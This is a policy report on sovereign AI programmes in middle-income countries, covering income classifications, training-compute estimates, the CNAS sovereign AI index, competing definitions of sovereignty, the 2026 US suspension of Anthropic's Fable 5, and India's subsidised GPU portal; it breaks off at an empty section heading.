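# Sovereign AI in middle-income states and the spread of frontier AI

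## Which countries and which technology

Sovereign AI usually means a government-backed effort to gain control over the computing, models or data behind the AI a country uses. The current wave began in 2023, mostly in rich states, and middle-income countries have since joined. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt and Kazakhstan are funding AI computing centres and language models in their own languages. Many of these governments, India's most openly, base their efforts on the public identity and payment systems built since about 2010. The effects may reach well beyond their borders, because more states with their own AI could mean more actors with access to dangerous capabilities, more developers who may or may not follow safety practices, and more parties to any international agreement on advanced AI.

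### Income classes

"Middle-income" is a World Bank category. Every 1 July the Bank sorts the world's economies into four groups by gross national income per person in the previous calendar year. Gross national income is everything a country's residents earn, at home or abroad. The Bank converts it into dollars using the Atlas method, which smooths out short swings in exchange rates, and adjusts the thresholds for inflation. The current groups apply from July 2026 to June 2027, the Bank's fiscal year 2027. The thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), and the countries listed are the ones that matter most in what follows.

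| Income group | National income per person, 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Mexico, China |
| High | more than $14,375 | United Arab Emirates (UAE), South Korea, Chile |

The two middle groups together hold more than a hundred economies, and the richest can have twelve times the income per person of the poorest. Income per person also does not show how much a government can afford in total. India is in the lower-middle group, but its population and budget let it run programmes that a smaller country with a higher income per person could not.

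A country can also move to another income group when little else about it has changed. Vietnam moved into the upper-middle group only in July 2026, along with the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). Vietnam moved up because its national income grew by an average of 10% a year from 2021 to 2025. Jordan moved up mostly because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group largely because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised its income per head. The groups still matter in practice because they help determine which countries can borrow on concessional terms.

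China is still a middle-income country. The website Human Progress reports that its income per person in 2025 was $14,230, which is $145 below the high-income line. But China is also one of the two countries whose companies build nearly all of the world's top-ranked models. The sections below therefore treat it as a supplier and a rival to the United States, and "middle-income countries" refers to the rest.

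### Middle powers and the Global South

Writers on AI policy often use two other labels as if they covered the same states. A middle power is a state with international influence but no frontier AI developer, whatever its income. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition of the term. For AI, they define it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models there.

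Sovereign AI has little to do with income, as the sample used by Schwab and colleagues shows. It consists of nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union, and only six of the nineteen are middle-income: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. It also includes the UAE, South Korea and Chile, which the World Bank classes as high-income. Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Egypt and Mexico are missing, but their absence doesn't reflect their importance, because Schwab and colleagues chose their cases partly for regional spread and partly for the languages their team could read.

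"Global South" is an even looser term, a political name for most of Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the developing parts of Asia, with no agreed list of members and no income threshold. It usually includes Chile, which is rich, and Uganda, which is too poor to be middle-income but has its own national language model project. Kazakhstan, a former Soviet republic, fits the term poorly. This report is about what states can afford and whom they depend on, so income class is a more useful criterion. Rich states such as the UAE and South Korea are included only for comparison.

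### What a model is made of

AI here mostly means large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for training once per model, but the cost of inference grows with the number of users, so even a state that trains no models has to find computing power for inference or rent it abroad.

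Both jobs run on accelerator chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs.

One example is A.X K1, a South Korean model that a consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom built under a government programme. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists its specifications. The model has 519 billion parameters. The consortium started training on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and later used 1,536, and the main run took about 73 days.

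The usual measure of a training run is its total of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its parameters on any given token, and its training text came to about 10 trillion tokens. If the model went through that text once, the sum is

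6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware's maximum output provides a check on this. One H200 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision the consortium used, so 1,536 of them running at full speed for 73 days would do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Real runs fall well short of that.

Lawmakers have begun to use such totals as thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10²⁶. Schwab and colleagues use the Californian threshold to decide which countries count as middle powers. They place even France and Canada below it, although the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models. Even at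 the hardware ceiling, the training compute of A.X K1 would be a fifth of the Californian threshold.

A developer can keep a model's parameters, also called weights, on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which makes the model closed. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes open-weight releases as those in which a developer makes the core parameters public. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

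Models that are free to download still cost money to run. At one byte per parameter, A.X K1 takes up 519 gigabytes, and an H200 chip has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so it takes four chips just to hold one copy. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need twenty. Serving a ministry or a school system requires running many copies at once.

Publication also lets others fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as court judgments in Hindi or medical notes in Arabic. Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters instead of random ones, and it costs a small fraction of the original run. Most governments with a national model project have fine-tuned a published model; the rest train from scratch, as SK Telecom's consortium did.

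### Where the frontier is in December 2026

The frontier models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads, and in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the same month, a slight improvement on another recent model. Companies release new models so often that any ranking is out of date within a few weeks.

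The underlying concentration changes much more slowly than the ranking. According to figures cited by CNAS, about 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI is in the United States and China. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says a frontier developer must have chips, large data centres, vast amounts of training data and world-class researchers. It concludes that building such models is not a realistic goal for most developing countries in the near future. Use has spread far more evenly than production. Within half a year of ChatGPT's release, half of its worldwide traffic came from middle-income countries, according to the same report.

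A country without a frontier developer can get a model from slightly behind the frontier. The usual measure of this distance is the lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best model and appearing in another model or class of models. In mid-2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It measured capability with a single index that combines many tests. The average gap on that index was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the four-month average still holds, a government that downloads the best open-weight model in December gets roughly what the leading companies were selling in August.

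National models trained from scratch are much further behind the frontier. The strongest model that a government in Jakarta or Cairo could host on its own machines is therefore nearly always foreign, so the government would need a reason other than raw capability to build its own.

### How large the movement is

The most complete count of these efforts is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). It defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. The index's method note gives the inclusion rules, which affect how to interpret the totals.

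The CNAS index includes a project only if it passes three tests. First, the government must have documented its support, for example in a law, contract or memorandum of understanding, and must contribute something tangible, whether money, land, tax credits or computing time. Second, the government must say that it aims to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for security, the economy, or language and culture. Third, the project must be substantial. A published budget must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. If the budget is not published, the CNAS researchers judge by the scale of the hardware or model and by evidence that public resources reach the project. Computing projects must be located in the country or its region. Subscriptions to a foreign company's model and national strategies with no technology behind them do not count. The index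 excludes the United States and China and starts on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

These floors are deliberately low, so that a poor country's modest project is not mistaken for a lack of ambition. The index also includes projects that governments have formally announced but not begun to build. CNAS warns that some of these may never be built, so the totals are best read as a count of commitments. The totals probably also miss some commitments, because the researchers depend on what governments publish and on what they can find in English or translate.

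*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, plus the European Union, as of June 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the compilers writing as consensusdrift, reports that the first edition of the index, with data up to January 2026, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. The index grew by 45 projects, but CNAS dates only 41 to the first half of 2026, so a few of the additions are presumably older projects that the researchers found late.

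Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and a fifth fewer in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is still higher than the total for all of 2024, and CNAS presents it as continued momentum.

The movement has reached poorer countries. In 2023 CNAS found 16 governments with projects, overwhelmingly wealthy ones in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. Ten countries entered the index for the first time in the first half of 2026: Egypt and Ghana in Africa; Cambodia, Nepal, Pakistan and the Philippines in Asia; Papua New Guinea in the Pacific; and Paraguay, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic in Latin America and the Caribbean. CNAS describes all ten as lower- and middle-income economies, but the World Bank classes Uruguay as high-income and the other nine as middle-income. Growth in the number of national AI strategies has also been strongest among lower-income economies, according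 to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Many of these countries have made only a limited commitment. Two in five countries in the index have just one project, while ten countries account for nearly 40% of all projects. India has the most, with eleven. It is also one of a handful, with South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, that have working programmes for computing, models and data.

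Infrastructure makes up 59% of governments' sovereign AI projects. It includes data centres, supercomputers, chip clusters and schemes that give researchers or firms access to them. Models make up 32% and data 9%. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62% in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026. Much of this work still depends on American suppliers, with Nvidia chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects and Meta's Llama the most common starting point for the models.

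Investment is far more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. By CNAS's count, the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed government investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These sums mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor guide to what has been built, but the differences between countries are too large for this mixing to explain. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has a budget of $3.54 billion. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative, one of the first computing projects in sub-Saharan Africa to enter the index, has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million and aims to serve about 100 users in its first year.

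## What "sovereign" AI means and why states want it

Researchers disagree on what makes an AI system sovereign, so a project can count under one definition but not another. CNAS has the loosest definition. Its index includes projects based on their state backing, purpose and size, regardless of who controls the result, so a data centre running an American model on American chips can qualify.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), instead defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own deliberate decisions about developing, deploying and governing AI. It describes full self-sufficiency as practically impossible and places countries along a spectrum of dependence. On this view, a country that buys all its AI abroad could still be sovereign if it chose its suppliers freely and could leave them.

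The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, holds a similar view. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) equate sovereignty with agency and choice. They add that a state must keep some fallback capacity for critical services in case it loses access to foreign systems. They also argue that going without frontier AI itself threatens sovereignty. A ministry that insisted on a weak domestic model could therefore be less sovereign than one that rented a strong foreign model.

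CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty". It divides AI into layers, such as energy, chips, data centres, models and applications, and a state can control some while importing others. India, for example, seeks control over data and language models but buys its chips from Nvidia and AMD and relies heavily on American cloud companies.

### Sovereignty as a formula

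Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, go furthest towards an exact definition. They work at the consulting firm Accenture and divide sovereignty into four pillars: data, computing, models and norms. The norms pillar covers how well a system fits local languages, values and cultural priorities. Each pillar has a score between 0 and 1, and the sovereignty index is their weighted average:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

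The weights add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Scores rise with spending, but each extra rupee adds less than the one before. The data score is D = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how efficiently the country turns money into capacity. The model score has an additional term, θDC, which is large only if the country has both data (D) and computing (C), so a country that buys chips but has no good text in its own languages gets nothing from that term.

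Singh and Sengupta then add openness, O, which runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. Openness brings benefits that level off, g·ln(1 + kO), and exposure to foreign pressure that rises steadily, pO. Suppose a government gives sovereignty a weight of α and risk a weight of λ. It does best where one more step towards openness adds as much benefit as risk, which works out at

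O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. A government that becomes more worried about dependence (a higher λ) should close up somewhat. Complete isolation is right only if even the first step towards openness costs more than it brings. The quantities are hard to measure, so the formula is more useful for the direction of a policy than for its size.

The index is a flawed measure of security because a high score in one pillar can offset a low score in another. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.9 each on data, models and norms and 0 on computing would have an index of 0.675, though it could not run any model without foreign computers.

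### Four tests

The definitions overlap on four practical questions, which a government can ask about any system it buys or builds.

Those who can switch off an AI system include the owner of the machines, the provider of the model and any government with legal power over either.

Anyone can inspect and change an open-weight model, but only the developer can do so with a closed one. Control can also weaken over time. Singh and Sengupta point out that updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services can each create a new foreign dependency, and they criticise India for having no coordinated way to manage models after release.

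Many governments require companies to store data inside the country, but a foreign company can still manage that data and a foreign court can still demand it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-based companies to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that worry about the Act is growing even among American allies.

A government that can replace a supplier in a week has much less to fear from a cut-off than one that needs three years.

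Three hard cases show how the tests work. One is a national supercomputer in India that G42, a technology group owned by the Emirati state, agreed in February 2026 to set up with the American chip company Cerebras and an AI university in Abu Dhabi. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes the money as Emirati, the chips as American and the rules as Indian, including a requirement to keep the data in India. The machine is rated at 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is roughly two and a half times the peak output of the 1,536 chips used to train South Korea's A.X K1, if both figures assume low-precision arithmetic.

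The other two cases are more common: a data centre that an American cloud company owns and runs in another country, and an American open-weight model that a government has fine-tuned and runs on its own machines.

| | Emirati-funded supercomputer in India | American cloud region abroad | Fine-tuned American open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | Its operator at once; Washington only slowly, by withholding parts and new chips | The cloud company, at once, by choice or under a US order | Only the government running it |
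| Who can inspect and change it | Its users, for the models they load onto it | The company for the platform; customers for their own software | The government, though it rarely knows the full training data |
| Whose law reaches the data | India's, plus US or Emirati law if a company from there holds the data | National law and US law | National law |
| How fast the state can replace it | Probably years | Probably months | Probably weeks, with another open-weight model |

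How much control a foreign government would have over the supercomputer depends mostly on who runs it from day to day. If an Indian agency does, a foreign government could withhold spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips, but it could not stop the machine. If G42's staff run it, Abu Dhabi could shut it down. Cerebras also has its own chip design, so changing suppliers would mean adapting software as well as buying new hardware.

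American cloud companies market their foreign data centres as sovereign, but these do worst on the tests. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects customers against spying but not against a shutdown. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues treat such promises as an admission that these products remain under US jurisdiction.

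The open-weight model does best, although it is entirely foreign. Its weak point is that the developer can always stop publishing new versions. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. The government also needs machines to run the model on, so it still faces the questions about chips and clouds.

### The case for building at home

Governments give many reasons for sovereign AI. In its review of national strategies, Chatham House found national security, economic growth, better public services and national values among them. But the central argument is about dependence, and it has four steps:

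1. AI will be essential to the economy and the state.
2. Foreign suppliers, or their governments, can cut off access.
3. Building at home removes that risk.
4. The protection is worth what it costs.

Few people in this debate deny that AI will be essential. The World Bank expects it to ease the skill shortages that hold developing countries back, and Song and colleagues warn that countries unable to use the best systems will come to depend on those that can. But these are reasons to secure access to AI at least as much as to own it. If AI is essential, a state that replaces a frontier model with a weaker domestic one suffers from the gap in capability every day, to protect itself against a cut-off that may never come.

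The best evidence that foreign suppliers can cut off access comes from June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

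The letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

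The order showed that Washington can withdraw an American model from the whole world within hours. It is weaker evidence that Washington would use this power against a particular country, because American customers lost the models too and access began to return after 19 days. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so a ministry using an older one would not have been affected. Still, a government that plans to run hospitals or tax offices on AI has to prepare for bad cases, including a sudden loss of access like this one.

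### How India and Brazil reacted

India is Anthropic's second-largest market. Two days after the order, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* on proposals in India for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models. Singh and Sengupta put the whole budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the country's main national AI programme, at about ₹100 billion, a fifth of what the proposed fund would spend each year.

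The government itself turned to diplomacy. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that includes India and aims to build AI supply chains without China. Krishnan told Seth (2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*) that American officials had said they would not cut off access to technology once they had provided it. Krishnan called this an assurance, but described it only as something the officials had mentioned, which gives India little to rely on in a dispute. It also doesn't cover technology that the United States never provides.

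Three months later, Brazil complained about that. Officials from Brazil and six other Latin American countries reported difficulty getting access to Mythos, which Anthropic offers without the usual safeguards to approved organisations to find and fix security flaws. Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) found the same problem with Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. Two Brazilian officials said they had approached Anthropic and were told that the decision was up to its top management. The day before the article appeared, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had called at the United Nations for rules on AI and criticised "techno-oligarchs".

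Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had all joined Pax Silica, but none had access to either programme. The exclusion matters in practice because organisations with these tools are publishing record numbers of security updates. The computer scientist Rodolfo Avelino told Folha that attackers can work backwards from an update to the flaw it fixes within days, sometimes hours. Countries that install updates slowly are therefore more exposed than before. A national model would not solve this unless it matched frontier models in cybersecurity, so the case supports bargaining for access more than building a model at home.

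### The World Bank's objections

The World Bank disputes the last two steps of the argument. It defines AI sovereignty as owning or controlling the physical resources behind AI, through local models, domestic chip making, subsidised computing and rules that keep data in the country. It accepts that such measures are rational for a state that wants to depend less on others, but warns that they can become a "development trap" for three reasons.

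The measures often miss their goal. Foreign laws can reach data that a country stores at home, new chip industries cannot match the scale of established ones, and a local data centre still needs foreign hardware and software. US export controls, for example, delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. These are strong objections to complete self-sufficiency, but most definitions of sovereign AI don't require it. Building at home also slows the effect of a cut-off. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours, but if the US stopped selling chips to a country, the chips already installed would keep running for years, giving the government time to find another supplier.

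Building at home also creates political problems. Data centres use a great deal of power and water, and residents have opposed them in Brazil, Mexico and the Malaysian state of Johor, the fastest-growing data centre hub in Southeast Asia. A private developer that meets resistance can move to another country, but a government that has made a data centre a matter of national sovereignty cannot, so it takes the blame and bears the financial loss if the project stalls. This is a good reason to choose sites carefully. But foreign companies' data centres provoke opposition too, so sovereignty adds only the problems that come from being unable to move the project abroad.

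The Bank's third objection is a "fragmentation doom loop". AI has large fixed costs, so it gets cheaper per user as more people share it. If training a model costs F, serving each user costs c and there are n users, the cost per user is F/n + c. If ten countries with ten million users each shared a model that cost $100 million to train, the training cost would be $1 per user. If each country trained its own $100 million model, it would be $10. The Bank argues that as more countries split off, building becomes more expensive for all of them. Small countries suffer most, while the large foreign companies keep selling to all of them.

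The waste is real, but the loop is doubtful. Departing countries would have to take enough business with them to raise costs for others, and most governments spend far too little on sovereign AI for that. The large American cloud companies, by contrast, are expected to spend around $600 billion on AI this year, about 2% of US GDP. The loop also matters much less for countries that fine-tune a published model, because someone else has already paid for most of the training.

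The Bank recommends a middle path between dependence and isolation: several suppliers for each layer, open-weight models, good data governance, and coalitions with like-minded countries. Song and colleagues would call most of that sovereignty, so part of the dispute is about the word. The rest is about how much computing a state should keep at home. Song and colleagues want a baseline for critical areas such as health care and national security, but say that governments often overstate how much they need.

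### Language, culture and bargaining power

Some arguments for national AI would hold even if no supplier ever cut anyone off, and the most practical concerns language. The World Bank notes that many developing countries' data are split among dozens or hundreds of language communities, each often too small to justify its own model. Where companies see no profit in serving those speakers, there is a clear case for public funding. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models, produced by a public-private partnership involving Nvidia, are an attempt to serve such speakers.

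The cultural argument for sovereign AI is that foreign models carry foreign assumptions. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korea. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan, which contradicted the Korean government's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models. But a government that trains a model to agree with it can use that model for propaganda, and even a democracy has to decide whose values count. Singh and Sengupta raise this problem for India, where the states often decide questions of language and culture while the central government owns the AI infrastructure.

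Neither argument requires a national data centre. Governments could achieve most of the same aims at far lower cost by collecting text, writing tests in local languages and fine-tuning a published model. Yet most new sovereign AI projects are infrastructure, so language and culture explain only part of what governments are buying.

Bargaining power is a better reason to own some computing. The United States and China both want other countries to adopt their technology, because more users lower their costs and spread their rules. A government with a workable alternative can ask for better terms even if it never uses it. According to Chatham House, Saudi Arabia has created its own AI company, HUMAIN, and the Chinese company Huawei supports the Saudi government's cloud services. Most middle-income countries have less to bargain with. The World Bank points out that owning the minerals used in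 chips gives a country little leverage unless it has the industry to process them, and that countries tend to follow the technology choices of the powers they trade with. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, states with closer ties to the European Union ratified the UN's biosafety protocol early, while those closer to the United States held back or stayed out.

### The comparison with oil

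Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI with the oil industry in the twentieth-century Middle East. Both came to stand for economic growth and national ambition, and in both cases governments signed contracts with foreign companies that affected the governments' authority. American and British oil companies held concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over land, and so controlled territory that the state nominally ruled. Today companies sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models, which lets them define what sovereignty means. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2023 that "every region and every country" needed to build sovereign AI. Such projects now reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

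The comparison has limits, which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies bought a resource that the host country owned, whereas AI companies sell one to it. Oil companies also had to go where the oil was, while an AI company can put a data centre almost anywhere.

Seizing a data centre would also give a state less lasting control than seizing an oilfield. Many oil-producing states eventually nationalised their industries, which they could do because the companies could not take the oilfields away. The World Bank describes a similar shift for data centres. Once a company has built one, it cannot easily move it, so the host government can demand higher taxes or even seize it. But AI chips fall behind within a few years, while an oilfield can produce for decades, so a government that seized a data centre would soon have to ask the same few companies for replacements.

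## Sovereign compute: chips, data centres and who supplies them

Sovereign compute means AI chips and data centres that a state owns, funds or can direct under its own law. It accounts for most new sovereign AI projects, although foreign companies supply nearly all the chips. A state can buy its own cluster, subsidise chips that private companies rent out, host a foreign company's data centre or share a facility with other countries. These options differ in who owns the chips and who loses money if they go unused.

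| Route | Who owns the chips | Who pays for idle chips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a cluster | The state or a public university | The state | Kazakhstan's first supercomputer |
| Subsidise rented chips | Private companies | The companies, unless the state guarantees demand | India's compute portal |
| Host a foreign data centre | A foreign company | The foreign company | Johor, Malaysia |
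| Share a regional facility | The institution that hosts it | The funders | African Compute Initiative, South Africa |

### Buying, hosting and sharing

Buying machines gives a state the most control, because no supplier can withdraw a machine that sits in the state's own building. It also takes the most money up front, and buyers may have to wait for a foreign government's permission, as Kazakhstan did when US export controls delayed its chips.

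India was buying computers for research long before the current AI wave. By September 2026, its National Supercomputing Mission, which began in 2015, had installed 40 supercomputers with a combined capacity of 68 petaflops (68 × 10¹⁵ operations a second), according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of 2 petaflops, so on paper 34 H100s could match all 40 supercomputers.

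They could not do so in practice, because the two ratings almost certainly count different kinds of arithmetic. Weather forecasting and physics need very precise numbers, while AI can use less precise ones, which chips process many times faster. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science gives both ratings for AIRAWAT, India's main public AI supercomputer, and a machine linked to it. They reach about 410 petaflops on AI work and 8.5 on scientific work, nearly a fifty-fold difference. The government has also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops) for a state data centre in Delhi, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If that is an AI rating, about 550 H100s would match it.

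Hosting data centres costs a government much less and suits countries with cheap power or land. Chatham House suggests that energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI. Johor has made Malaysia a major host. Even the UAE, which is far richer, relies on OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia for Stargate UAE, a planned campus of up to 5 gigawatts.

Jobs are a poor reason to host a data centre. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a $300 million investment by the US government's development finance agency in Africa Data Centres, a private operator, created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. That is about $3 million per job. A host country gets more from a share of the computing capacity, which it can write into the contract, than from the jobs.

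Sharing a cluster spreads its cost, which suits countries too small to fully use one. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative has a $4.2 million grant and plans to serve about 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year. According to CNAS, the university has not disclosed which chips it will use or how it will divide computing time among its partners. That division matters most to the other universities, which will depend on Cape Town's decisions and on South African law. Larger African plans are still mostly promises, including the $60 billion Africa AI Fund that 49 countries have endorsed.

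### India's compute portal

India's main scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises rented chips. More than 40% of its five-year budget goes to computing. Companies bid to supply chips through an online portal, and the government pays part of the users' bills. The bidders, which include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, offer chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

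India's government originally wanted 10,000 chips. The first bidding round brought in 18,693, of which 12,896 were H100s, and by March 2026 the total was 38,231, according to the news agency IANS (2026). Private companies own these chips, so India has computing on its own soil but less direct control over it than a state cluster would give.

Users pay an average of about ₹65, or roughly 70 US cents, per GPU-hour (one chip for one hour). The average winning bid is about ₹115, of which the government can pay up to 40%. An H100 cost users ₹92 an hour in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The Centre for Society and Policy found that international cloud companies charge $3.67 to $4.10 an hour for the A100, the H100's predecessor. The subsidy explains only part of the difference, since AIRAWAT charges researchers about ₹160 an hour for an A100 without any subsidy, about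 half the international price.

Researchers, students, startups, small companies and government bodies can apply. Established researchers can qualify by having, for example, five papers, each cited at least five times by other authors. The portal's operator, IndiaAI, automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, and a government committee reviews larger ones. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, the committee also reviews every request for a subsidy, so almost anyone who wants the subsidised price has to wait. The committee accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. A startup that finishes its application on the 26th waits about six weeks for a decision.

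The automatic limit of 5,000 GPU-hours is also small. It is enough to run 50 chips for about four days, whereas training South Korea's A.X K1 took between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours.

Government entities have been the largest group of users, with 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026. Startups and small companies had 76, and universities and researchers had 27.

### Why many of the chips are idle

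Users have taken up much less computing than the portal offers, although published figures differ. The Centre for Society and Policy found that the portal had allocated 22,754 chips by November 2025, about two-thirds of those available the previous May. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported that 15,114 of about 40,000 chips were in use, with just over 300 users. A month later, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth were in use. The Centre's figure is for allocated chips and the other two are for chips in use, which accounts for some of the gap.

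The government's own figures are also hard to reconcile. In August it told parliament that it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. But by the previous November it had committed ₹4.4 billion in subsidies, enough for more than 70 million hours even at about ₹60 an hour, the largest subsidy available on a high-end chip.

Telecomlive blames slow allocation, long deployment times and users' lack of money. Even with the full subsidy, a startup pays 60% of the bill. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports further complaints from people in the industry. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said a seven-day limit on leases creates risk for companies that fine-tune models. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the chips suit inference better than training large models and that AIRAWAT had suffered outages.

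In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government now plans to let suppliers rent chips to anyone in the world at commercial rates. For the next 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of chip time from the suppliers and pass it on to users, rather than paying a share of each user's bill as before.

This moves the cost of idle chips from the companies to the state. If the government bought every hour of those five years at the average bid price, it would pay about ₹50 billion, roughly half the Mission's entire budget. It could recover some of that from users, but only if there is demand for the chips.

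Critics of India's AI mission disagree about the remedy. The Takshashila Institution wants the government to give users vouchers for any compliant cloud company, with no committee involved, and to require those users to publish their models and data in return. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to subsidising chips at all, because computing gets cheaper every year without public money and chips are out of date within a few years. Sahdev would instead spend the money on data, which India can draw from its many languages.

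Sahdev's argument is strong on cost but leaves out security. Even idle chips inside the country have some value as a reserve in case foreign supply is cut off. But the reserve is useful only if the government can claim the chips in an emergency, which becomes harder as suppliers sign contracts with foreign customers.

### Who supplies the chips

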